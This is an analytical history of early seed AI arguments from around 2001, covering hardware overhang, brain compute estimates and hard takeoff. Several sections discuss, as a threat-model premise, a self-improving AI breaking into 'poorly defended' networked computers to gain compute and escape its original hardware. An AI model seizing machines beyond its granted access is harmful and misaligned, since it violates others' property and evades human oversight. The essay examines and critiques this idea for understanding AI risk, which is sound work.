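# Hardware overhang and the seizure of networked computers in early seed AI scenarios

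## Seed AI and the argument from cheap hardware

Around 2000, a small group of people on email lists came to think that an AI program able to rewrite itself might run on modest computers, that such computers would exist well before anyone wrote the program, and that if the program needed more machines, it could break into other people's over the internet. Together, these beliefs made it plausible that an AI would go from human ability, or less, to far beyond it within days. Writers on AI now use the term "hardware overhang" for the surplus computing power in this scenario, meaning what already exists beyond the needs of one AI when its software first works.

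Most of the argument appears in a short exchange on one of these lists, the Extropians list. On 24 May 2001, in the thread *making microsingularities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) remarked that "a significant faction" thought a slow singularity was, "well, silly". Spike Jones, another subscriber, questioned this. If someone built a seed AI "now, this year", he asked, wouldn't the world's computers be too limited for anything but a slow singularity? Yudkowsky replied on 25 May that the internet already held enough computing power for a greater-than-human intelligence. He added that Eugene Leitl and Christine Peterson preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power. When the thread later turned to whether anyone would want such an outcome, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote on 29 May that the original question was whether a fast rise was possible, and that desirability was a separate matter.

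### The lists and the institute

The Extropians list was a meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Many members were libertarians, and most were optimistic about technology. Yudkowsky started two narrower lists out of it. The charter of the first, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, names the Extropians list as its "original parent" and includes a promise to pool the members' time, brains, influence and money. The second, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 had a moderator, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list for advanced topics, not a "free speech" one. It was probably easier to dispute the basics on the Extropians list, where the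 objections of May 2001 appeared.

"Singularity" in these circles meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The undated *Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Gordon Worley, defines a singularitarian as someone who advocates that event and works to produce it, not someone who merely expects it. The singularitarians soon had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines. Its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. Yudkowsky was twenty when it was founded. He was a research fellow at the institute, which intended to write the software for the hardware he told Jones was already out there.

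### Seed AI, hard takeoff, slow singularity

The standard description of a seed AI comes from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), which set out how to bring about the Singularity by 2010, or preferably 2005. A seed AI is "initially dumber than human", but it can redesign itself to become more intelligent and then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. The programmers therefore only have to write something good enough at improving programs to start the process, not a human-level mind. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the best existing example. It combined general rules of thumb with models of particular domains and had done promising work in game-playing and circuit design. Eurisko had not gone on to surpass human intelligence, however, and the plan called for a much richer architecture.

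A hard takeoff is a rise in an AI's intelligence from roughly human level or below to far above it within hours, days or weeks. This time scale comes from Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study published three weeks after the exchange with Jones. *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts a hard takeoff ("weeks or hours to superintelligence") with a slow takeoff ("months or years to transhumanity"). Yudkowsky assumes a hard takeoff partly as a safety margin, but he also thinks an extremely rapid takeoff is the most likely outcome.

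The rival picture is the slow singularity, in which greater-than-human intelligence spreads through society over years or decades. Yudkowsky (2001), answering Samantha Atkins on 28 May, described it, not very generously, as one in which people build an AI equal to a human being and for the next half-century it just "hangs around in the same place". An argument against a fifty-year stall does not rule out a rise that takes two years, which would not be a hard takeoff either.

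### The machines of 2001

Early writers compared computers with brains in operations per second, or ops. The unit is loose because an operation can mean one processor instruction or an event in a nerve cell that the writer treats as equivalent. Robert Bradbury (2001), replying to Yudkowsky in the same thread, put an ordinary networked machine at about 10^9 ops, which is consistent with desktop processors that ran at around a billion clock cycles per second.

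Programmers who wanted more computing power could build a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary PCs joined by a fast local network and working on one problem. A hundred PCs would give about 10^11 ops on Bradbury's figure, if the program divided well among them. The fastest supercomputer in mid-2001, IBM's ASCI White at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, reached about 7 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second on the standard Linpack benchmark. Supercomputers already differed from groups of PCs more in size and wiring than in kind. Yudkowsky noted that supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of Pentium processors wired together.

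Millions of home PCs may have equaled many supercomputers in total processing power, but they could exchange very little of what they computed. A telephone modem, still the usual home connection, received at most 56 kilobits per second, while an ordinary office network carried 100 megabits per second, about 1,800 times as much.

Bradbury estimated the computing power of the whole internet at 10^19 ops, assuming 10^10 machines at 10^9 ops each, and that of a human being at 10^16 or more. If the human estimate is right, an AI would need about ten million PCs to match one person at human speed, or one machine in a thousand. These are rough figures from an email, and the machine count is certainly too high, since it exceeds the number of people then alive. With 10^8 machines, the same ten million PCs would be one in ten.

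### Four premises and a conclusion

This section reconstructs the argument from plans, an FAQ and emails. Nobody on the lists set it out in numbered steps, and the participants might well have divided it differently.

- **P1.** A seed AI needs little computing power.
- **P2.** Software is the missing part, so spare hardware will exist when the software arrives.
- **P3.** The AI can take control of networked machines.
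- **P4.** Those machines would make it more intelligent.
- **Conclusion.** Takeoff is fast.

In its strongest form, P1 holds that the machines in the programmers' own room are enough to carry the AI to superintelligence. In a weaker form, they are enough until the AI programs well, after which it needs more. Yudkowsky's own position changed. The body of *The Plan to Singularity* has the final program running on rented supercomputers, at a cost that would require large-scale funding. It also urges singularitarians to encourage software that uses a lot of computing power, so that the industry will build bigger machines to rent out. This suggests that he was not sure hardware was plentiful. A note added after the founding of the Singularity Institute explains that a seed AI may take "fewer resources than previously thought". However, most of the note is about people and organisation, and how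 a private research team could now do what had seemed to require a whole industry, so it gives only weak support to P1 as a claim about computers.

P2 was more widely accepted. Worley reports that the singularitarians who thought the Singularity could happen at once believed that the hardware existed and the software did not, and his own opinion was that software is the key. Yudkowsky likewise denied that AI was a matter of a few simple principles "and a lot of hardware". But P2 also contains an inference. If ideas are what is missing, and computers keep getting cheaper during the search for them, then the longer the search takes, the more the available hardware will exceed what the AI needs. This holds only if the machines were sufficient to begin with or become so during the search. The absence of a working program cannot establish that, because a shortage of hardware would also leave everyone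 without one. However, Worley's FAQ also describes a fallback in which, by 2040 at the latest, one could find the program by brute force, using a genetic algorithm that tries out code until something works. In that scenario a very large amount of hardware makes up for the missing insight, so it is no longer obvious that software is the scarce part.

The phrase about poorly defended computing power combines two separate claims, P3, which is about security, and P4, which is about whether a mind can use scattered machines on slow lines once it has them. Yudkowsky (2001) defended both in *AI over the Internet* on 27 May. He wrote that he would not want to develop an AI on the internet at first, but that a reasonably mature seed AI that began on a "tight Beowulf network" could adapt itself to run there, and that neither firewalls nor network delays would be a serious obstacle to it. He was answering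 James Rogers (2001), who had opened the thread and thought P4 plainly false for essentially every plausible AI design. Bradbury mainly doubted P3. He had moved several machines behind a firewall after an intruder got into his own system, and he assumed that companies took more care than he did.

The conclusion also requires that a more intelligent AI improve itself quickly, which none of the four premises establishes. The definition of a seed AI more or less assumes this, but Bradbury did not accept it. He argued that humans have no idea how to comprehend or redesign themselves, so if the whole net amounted to one human equivalent, there was no reason to expect it to do better. It would lack the spare capacity to make many altered copies of itself and discard the failures. Yudkowsky could reply that a seed AI, unlike a human, is built to work on its own code, but that is a claim about the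 AI's design, which seizing more computers would not make true.

### Which premises can fail

If P1 is true in its strongest form, the original cluster is enough for everything, and the argument does not need P3 or P4. The AI has no need of other people's machines, so a perfectly secure internet would not slow it down. Rogers rejected P4 and concluded that a fast takeoff "via an Internet AI" was out of the question. Yet in the same message he called a "usable basement AI" perfectly feasible, one that grew by adding machines "on an extremely local basis". His objection rules out the route through the internet, but whether it also rules out a hard takeoff depends on how far the basement AI could get by itself. He did not address that question, which concerns P1 and self-improvement.

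If P1 is false and the AI does need something like ten million PCs, the argument depends much more on P3 and P4, and both must be true. The AI gains nothing by controlling machines that cannot work on the problem; Rogers called undefended computing power "absolutely worthless" in that case. P3 does have a lawful substitute, since the AI's owners can rent machines. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed this in place of an earlier plan to run the final program distributed over the internet. Yudkowsky dropped the earlier plan because it invited public protest and regulation. He does not mention slow connections as a reason, and he still recommended the spread of encryption "just in case it turns out we do need distributed computing". Renting a supercomputer also reduces the problem with P4, because its processors sit close together on fast links, but on Bradbury's figure for a human being, running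 one mind at human speed would have taken some 1,400 machines like ASCI White.

P2 can also fail. If hardware turns out to be the bottleneck, the first seed AI appears when the largest available machine can only just run it, and no comparable hardware is idle nearby. A fast takeoff then requires the AI to reduce its hardware needs by writing better code, so that something like P1 becomes true only after the AI is running. *Singularity Analysis*, an undated essay that replies to the transhumanist philosopher Max More, considers this possibility. Its author expects an AI that understands its own architecture to optimise its old abilities dramatically and spread into the internet, but allows that it might still stall below human level, "still lacking the raw computing power".

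An AI could also gain computing power by designing new hardware. In the loop that Worley describes, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, and the infinite series is over within two years. The AI wouldn't need to seize computers or rely on an existing surplus, but someone or something would have to manufacture each new chip at the same accelerating pace. Worley thought that the state of nanotechnology ruled out a hard takeoff in the near present.

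The route through the internet works only if the weaker form of P1 is true. Hal Finney (2001) explained why in the *AI over the Internet* thread. If the AI needs the net's resources to become superhuman, but needs superhuman skill to redesign itself for such an awkward system, it can never begin. Finney thought the AI might escape this problem because it would need that skill only in software architecture, so "an idiot savant super-coder AI" might make the leap. Such a program would still have to reach that level on the machines it started with.

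## How much hardware a seed AI was thought to need

According to P1, modest machines would be enough for something like Finney's super-coder. Nobody had a working seed AI to measure, but the human brain can program, and there were several estimates of the computing power needed to do its work. The human-equivalent is the computing power needed to run one human-level mind at human speed. Around 2000, estimates of it ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17 ops, a factor of ten thousand. Much of the spread comes from two ways of estimating operations from nerve cells.

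### Counting synapses

A synapse is a junction at which one nerve cell passes a signal to another. If each signal stands for a small amount of computing, one can multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second and the information in each signal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did this with round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

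He gave the result as 10^17 ops, so he rounded down and counted each bit as one operation. The biology does not determine how many operations a bit should count as.

Slightly different inputs give a much lower total. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put the brain at a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, a fifth of Bostrom's synapse count. Multiplying Yudkowsky's synapse count by 100 signals per second, and by one operation per signal instead of five, gives 10^16 ops. Bradbury gave the same figure, though he may well have reached it another way.

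Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the background noise. A program on reliable hardware would not need this redundancy. He also thought the estimate could be too low, because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. A simulation that tracked time in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would need ten times the computing power. He left this out because the other figures in his estimate already seemed too high.

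### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the thin layer of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. A computer program could already do the same job, so he measured how much computing power the program needed and scaled that up to the whole brain. This method avoided having to estimate the computation done by each synapse.

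Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying a signal from one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for a comparable detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has roughly 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

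The retina estimate seems fairly solid, since people had written the programs and could count the instructions, but the scaling to the whole brain is much less so. In the 1980s Moravec also started from 10^9 ops for the retina, but, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the whole brain. The 1998 article gives about 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12. A later version, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, scales by weight, comparing 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina with a 1,500-gram brain to get a ratio of 75,000. The same retina estimate can therefore give anything from 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain, depending on whether it is scaled by neuron count or by weight.

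Using any of these ratios also means assuming that the rest of the brain does about as much per cell or per gram as the retina. Bostrom suspected that it does less, because evolution has probably had more opportunity to optimise low-level tasks such as edge detection than higher thought. If so, 10^14 is too high. In a 2005 postscript he added that people had since reproduced the early stages of hearing in software, and that scaling up from these also gave 10^14 for the whole brain. This is a useful check, but early hearing is another low-level sensory task, so the result provides little evidence about the tissue people use to plan or write programs.

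Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. This is about one thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the numbers agree. I would not give this check much weight, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have been about as easy to justify.

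Moravec's 10^14 assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. Bostrom pointed out that unless researchers can work out how to build such programs without first building a whole brain, this efficiency becomes available only after human-equivalent AI exists. In that case, the first AI would need hardware closer to the higher figure, and the lower one would apply to its successors.

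### What the estimates mean in desktops

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* put high-end desktop computers at 1,000 MIPS, which agrees with Bradbury's 10^9 ops for an ordinary networked machine. At that speed, a good desktop of 2001 could do roughly the work of one human retina. The table converts the estimates into machines of that speed and into supercomputers like ASCI White.

| Estimate | Method | Ops | Desktops of 2001 | Machines like ASCI White |
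|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 100,000 | 14 |
| Bradbury, 2001 | Figure in an email | 10^16 | 10 million | 1,400 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapse count | 10^17 | 100 million | 14,000 |

The last column is rough because ASCI White's score is measured in floating-point operations, while MIPS measure instructions. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, used an empirical relationship between the two units to convert Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. The same formula gives about 10^9 for a 1,000-MIPS desktop. This change of units alone reduces the number of desktops needed to match the brain from 100,000 to about 28,000.

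Desktops fall further short on memory than on speed. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse, which gives the brain 100 million megabytes. A typical PC of 2001 had perhaps 256 megabytes, so it would take about 400,000 of them to match the brain's memory, compared with 100,000 to match its speed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also argues that operations per second become a less relevant measure as computers grow, because the connections needed to keep processors in quick contact increase faster than the number of processors. TEPS measures how fast a computer can move through a network of linked data. A hundred thousand networked desktops may therefore be much less capable than one computer with a hundred thousand times the speed of a desktop.

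P1 should be judged against the hardware in the programmers' own room. A cluster of a hundred PCs has about 10^11 ops, which on Moravec's 1998 scale corresponds to 1.5 cubic centimetres of brain, or approximately a rat's. A human-equivalent mind would not fit into the cluster's memory. Even if it did, the cluster would need 1,000 days to do one day's thinking at Moravec's figure of 10^14 ops, and more than 2,700 years at Bostrom's 10^17. To run at human speed on a hundred PCs, a seed AI would have to need at most a thousandth of Moravec's figure, or a millionth of Bostrom's.

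That may still be possible for a program that starts below human level. But it means the brain estimates do not support P1 by themselves. Someone who believes P1 also has to assume that a well-designed AI would need far less computing power than a brain.

### The brain as an upper bound

The argument for this addition is that the brain's computing power is an upper bound on what general intelligence requires. Brains produce general intelligence, so a computer of the same power is enough with the right program. The program could need less, because it would not have to copy the brain's handicaps.

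One handicap of human programmers is that evolution never selected for writing code. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that humans lack a "codic cortex", a region that would do for source code what the visual cortex does for sight. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter painting pixel by pixel. An AI could have such a faculty from the start. Brains can be very inefficient at tasks they did not evolve for, such as arithmetic. Moravec rated the human brain at 100 million MIPS, but put its general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. If programming is more like arithmetic than like vision, a seed AI might need only a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power.

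The brain's other handicap is that its neurons are slow. Bostrom estimates that a neuron sends an average of 100 signals per second, while a processor in 2001 ran through about a billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. *Creating Friendly AI* lists the faster clock speed of transistors among the reasons AIs might go far beyond the human level very quickly. Yudkowsky also lists the ability to add more computing power, so he thought extra hardware would speed up an AI's rise, as well as being something the AI might need to begin.

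It's easy to count the slowness of neurons twice, though. The figure of 10^17 ops already multiplies the number of synapses by their low signalling rate, so a computer that performs the same operations needs all 10^17 ops, however fast its individual parts are. Fast parts lower the requirement only if they allow a method that needs fewer operations, which they might. In one second a brain has time for only about a hundred signals in a row, so it has to do a great deal in parallel, and some of that work may be wasted. A fast processor can use the result of one step to skip work that the result has made unnecessary. How much this would save for general intelligence depended on algorithms that nobody had.

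A sceptic could also argue that the estimates set the upper bound too low. Blue Brain, a project begun in 2005 by IBM and a Swiss university, set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail and in real time on a machine capable of 22.8 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, two hundred times his original figure. (This is consistent with a brain of 10^10 neurons. With 10^11 neurons, the figure would be ten times higher.) He did not think intelligence requires so much detail, and he bet that simple standard elements could replace real neurons. Still, someone who could build a mind only by copying a brain, without knowing which details matter, would need enough hardware to simulate all of them.

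Bostrom allowed that very advanced optimisation might further reduce the computing power an AI needed relative to the brain, but thought the entry level would probably be no less than about 10^14 ops. The best measured case was again chess, which, like programming, is a task evolution did not prepare humans for. Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3,000 desktops, to beat the best human player, even though its builders could write down the rules of the game completely. Programming could require less computing power than that, or far more.

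Running Lenat's Eurisko on newer machines would have been the obvious way to test P1. Eurisko dated from around 1980, and by Moravec's account the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. A desktop of 2001 was a thousand times faster. If Eurisko had kept improving with the extra power, that would have been real evidence for P1. But the source code was not available. Yudkowsky wrote that if it were, a thousand programmers would be playing with it.

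Moravec drew nearly the opposite lesson from those thirty years. He thought AI had made little progress because its hardware hadn't improved, and he noted that programs began to read text and recognise speech soon after computing power started to rise in the 1990s. Bostrom agreed that early AI could not have succeeded on the machines it had. This doesn't refute the upper-bound argument, because both were explaining why insect-level computing power was too little, and a hundred PCs had much more than that. But the people who had done the most work on the estimates used them to predict when large machines would be powerful enough, not to argue that a small one would be. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 ops between 2004 and 2008, and Moravec expected the same power in cheap machines in the 2020s.

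### Basement, rental, or not yet

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* treats the hardware requirement as something to find out by trying. In the plan's last stage, the programmers run a seed AI called Elisson on their own computers. It rewrites itself, "exhibits flashes of smartness", and then visibly reaches the limits of that hardware. Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities. The Singularity Institute might already have adequate hardware in its basement. It might be able to rent the hardware "for a few days and a couple of million bucks". Or adequate hardware might not exist yet, in which case the attempt on the best available machine fails and the programmers continue their research until a significantly better supercomputer comes along. The plan then assumes, "for the sake of discussion", that adequate hardware turns up.

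Only the basement case is P1 in its strongest form, and on the figures above it requires an AI that needs no more than a thousandth of a brain's computing power. Pricing a supercomputer makes the rental case easier to compare with the estimates. In a postscript of October 1998, Bostrom mentions IBM's $85 million contract for the machine that became ASCI White, which was to run at 10^13 ops. Over a working life of four years (my assumption), that is about $58,000 a day, excluding electricity and staff. Two million dollars would then pay for eleven such machines for three days, or about 10^14 ops. This is surprisingly close to Moravec's 1998 figure, but nobody had eleven of these machines to rent. Bradbury's 10^16 would take about a hundred times the budget.

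The rental case also depends on takeoff finishing within the few days of rented time. If takeoff took six months, renting even one machine at the same rate would cost more than $10 million, while the best guess in the plan for starting the whole institute was $100,000. The reasoning is therefore somewhat circular: the hardware is affordable because takeoff is fast, and takeoff is fast partly because the hardware is adequate.

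Yudkowsky argued that a few days on a rented computer might be enough, because he expected an AI near human intelligence to make its own architecture more efficient and so become more intelligent on the same machine. The computer would only have to get the AI past a threshold, after which the AI would need less hardware for the same level of intelligence. I find this coherent, but it means that the AI needs the most hardware at the threshold, when its code is still human-written and probably at its least efficient.

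The plan also has two ideas for getting more out of existing machines before that point. One is a self-optimising compiler, which Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out. This one would contain enough AI to understand the logic of a program, rewrite it as efficient machine code, and eventually do the same to its own source. The plan called for a new programming language, Flare, which would be easy for an AI to read and modify but slow to run. A version of Flare for parallel computing would probably run ten times slower than the ordinary version on a single processor. With the compiler, Flare programs would run as fast as programs in C++ or assembly language, the fast languages of the day.

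So the compiler would mostly recover speed lost by choosing a slow language. A tenfold or even hundredfold speedup would help, but it would not close the gap between a hundred PCs and 10^14 ops, let alone 10^17. Larger savings would have to come from better algorithms, which Yudkowsky did not expect at this stage. He thought the result would be a superbly optimised design with perhaps a few new tricks, but would still lack the spark of creativity needed to invent a wholly new design.

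The other idea was that such a compiler would make a new kind of chip worth building. Manufacturers could fit a thousand primitive processors onto one chip but had no reason to, because programmers did not know how to use them. If software could spread any program over them automatically, supercomputers might have a billion processors, which Yudkowsky thought would "with any luck at all" be more than enough to run a seed AI. At a modest 10^8 ops each, they would reach 10^17, the top of the range in the table and about equal to Bostrom's upper figure. Yudkowsky was willing to plan for a machine this powerful, but he added that the plan did not rely on it, since chips take time to develop.

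Elsewhere in the plan, the amount of hardware needed depends on how good the design is. In case nanotechnology arrived before AI, Yudkowsky proposed having a "brute force" seed AI ready, which would run on computers built from molecular parts and make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, which he believed examined two billion moves per second to Kasparov's two, and he speculated that it was therefore about a billionth as smart. (Moravec gives 200 million positions per second, which would make it about a hundred-millionth as smart.) He left open whether anyone could reach human smartness by brute force, but thought that human evolution made it worth trying. If a clever design can run in a basement and a stupid one needs nanocomputers, then there is no single answer to how much hardware a seed AI needs, and P1 depends on the quality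 of the programmers' ideas.

He also knew that others had made this bet and been wrong. The founders of AI, he wrote, had worked on computers less powerful than a modern pocket calculator, so it was unsurprising that they adopted theories of cognition "that promised success with those limited resources". The same suspicion could apply to a small institute with a hundred PCs. In his later note about needing fewer resources, he credited a better understanding of seed AI but gave no figure for computing power. He kept the older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

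### Later estimates

Further research on the brain has not narrowed the estimates much. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave 10^16 calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and a higher figure for one that captures the behaviour of every neuron and connection. Ten years later, AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, the article in which Grace converted Moravec's figure, priced the full range of estimates, from $3 an hour for Moravec's to $1 trillion an hour for the highest. The article prices Kurzweil's 10^16 at $1,000 an hour, so the range corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second.

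The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk, among other things. It compares four methods. The mechanistic method is a more careful version of the synapse count, and estimates separately how many signals cross synapses each second and how many FLOP to count for each one. The functional method is Moravec's, which scales up from a part of the brain that a program can imitate. The third method uses physical limits, such as the energy a brain has available for computing, and the fourth compares how much communication a computer and a brain can support.

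Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and he put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. His middle figure lies between Moravec's and Bradbury's, so the estimates from around 2000 were centred about where his much longer study later put them. But his range from 10^15 to 10^21 spans a factor of a million, while Bostrom's two bounds in 1998 were a factor of a thousand apart. If anything, the range has widened at the top, because Carlsmith took more seriously the possibility that fine biological detail matters.

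In 2001, 10^15 FLOP per second would have required about a million desktops, or ten thousand times the computing power of the cluster in the basement. That figure covers only running a mind whose software already exists. In a related post, Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, and training requires additional computing power.

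## What hardware overhang means

An estimate of the computing power one mind needs has little bearing on takeoff until someone compares it with what the AI can get. Hardware overhang is the ratio between the two at the moment when the software first works:

overhang = (computing power the AI can obtain) / (computing power one human-equivalent needs)

At an overhang of 1, the AI has just enough hardware to run one human-level mind at human speed. At 100 it can run a hundred copies, or perhaps one mind a hundred times as fast if the program divides well among the processors. Below 1, the software works but thinks more slowly than a person. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes the same idea without the ratio, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If people use that hardware for AI, many other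 powerful systems will soon join the first. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software is developed while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a time.

Even if the world's hardware stays the same, the overhang varies greatly with how much of it the AI "can obtain". On Bradbury's figures, a hundred PCs in the programmers' own room gave an overhang of 1/100,000 in 2001, while control of the whole internet would have given 1,000, or about 10 with a more realistic count of the machines.

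The denominator of the ratio has to be the hardware that a particular program needs. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways. Its author asked some friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods people could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. By that standard, there may have been an overhang for decades without any consequences. Measuring the overhang when the software first works avoids this problem, because it uses the hardware needs of a program that exists.

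### What a late program finds waiting

Suppose a research group can afford a machine just powerful enough to run one human-equivalent AI, but nobody has written the program yet. The group's budget stays the same, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. If someone writes the program t years later, the overhang is 2^(t/1.5). The last column of the table assumes the most favourable case, in which the AI can turn all its extra hardware into speed.

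| Software arrives after | Doublings | Overhang | Time to do a human year's thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 5 years | 3.3 | 10 | 36 days |
| 10 years | 6.7 | 100 | 3.6 days |
| 20 years | 13.3 | 10,000 | 51 minutes |

The slower the progress in software, the larger the jump when it succeeds. If a field needs twenty years to find the program instead of five, the overhang is a thousand times larger. On these assumptions, someone who thinks AI is far away because the ideas are difficult has more reason to worry about a hard takeoff, though they would ordinarily seem to have less.

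The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, though. If the doubling time is three years rather than 18 months, a twenty-year delay gives an overhang of 100, not 10,000. The starting date is uncertain too. The brain estimates from around 2000 spanned a factor of ten thousand, or twenty years of doublings at the faster rate, so two people who agree on when the program will arrive could still disagree about the overhang by that factor. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a 30 percent chance that hardware as powerful as a brain, at no more than the brain's running cost, already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive later. By that stricter standard of affordability, the twenty-year delay may not have begun.

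### Why software might come last

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford examined this consequence in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. They begin with an argument they attribute to Moravec and others. The argument is that processing power greater than a human brain's will become inexpensive within several decades, and that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

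Sandberg (2010) set out their response in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* the day after the talk. He found it plausible that hardware would become cheap enough. He was also fairly sympathetic to the claim that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence as AIs produce better AIs, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

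Much of the talk was about whether better hardware had improved AI. Shulman and Sandberg found that AI progress was weakly linked to hardware in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, and had made larger datasets usable, but better software often led to larger improvements. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence.

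Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another however many people are available. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people can do in ten. Researchers also have to see the result of one experiment before they know what to try next. He therefore expected slow and intermittent progress if software was the bottleneck.

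The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If Moravec was right that AI programs ran on much the same machines until 1990, then for half of the period most of the new capacity never reached the programs it was supposed to improve. This objection doesn't affect the point about serial bottlenecks, which concerns how research works and would hold whatever machines people had used.

Sandberg then asked how much hardware would be around when the first human-level AI appeared. He assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware it has, whether the extra goes into speed, deeper thinking or more copies. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AI runs on about the largest machine its builders can afford. The overhang is then close to 1, and the explosion is at first limited by how fast people make more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware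 has already improved beyond what the AI needs, and the builders can run many copies straight away. So an optimist about software should expect an early singularity that starts at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity.

There seem to be at least two ways to avoid an overhang. Hardware could stop getting cheaper soon after it meets the requirement for human-level AI, or useful software could arrive gradually. If weaker AI programs earn money for years beforehand, their owners will buy up the cheap machines, and the first human-level program will mostly replace others that are only slightly worse. Sandberg had in mind a breakthrough after "endless disappointing performance", during which nobody would have much reason to use the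 hardware for AI. His account of the early case also leaves out the possibility that an AI would reduce its own hardware needs, which Yudkowsky expected.

Sandberg considered the late, sharp case dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the large advantage of getting there first would tempt people to compromise on safety. He suggested building institutions that could cope with an unexpected breakthrough, and perhaps even slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered removing the software limits early, so that AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce, but thought this would probably be very hard. He had more hope for brain emulation, software that reproduces a scanned brain, because he expected hardware to be its main limit. But if neuroscience held it back instead, the wait would create the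 same overhang.

### From the idea to the term

Sandberg put "hardware overhang" in quotation marks in that post, an early use of the phrase and possibly the first. The singularitarians of 2000 and 2001 certainly had the idea, since P2 contains it, but the phrase "poorly defended" computing power concerns the security of the machines more than the size of the surplus. Someone on the lists may well have used "hardware overhang" too, since the archives are large, but the argument of May 2001 did not depend on the term.

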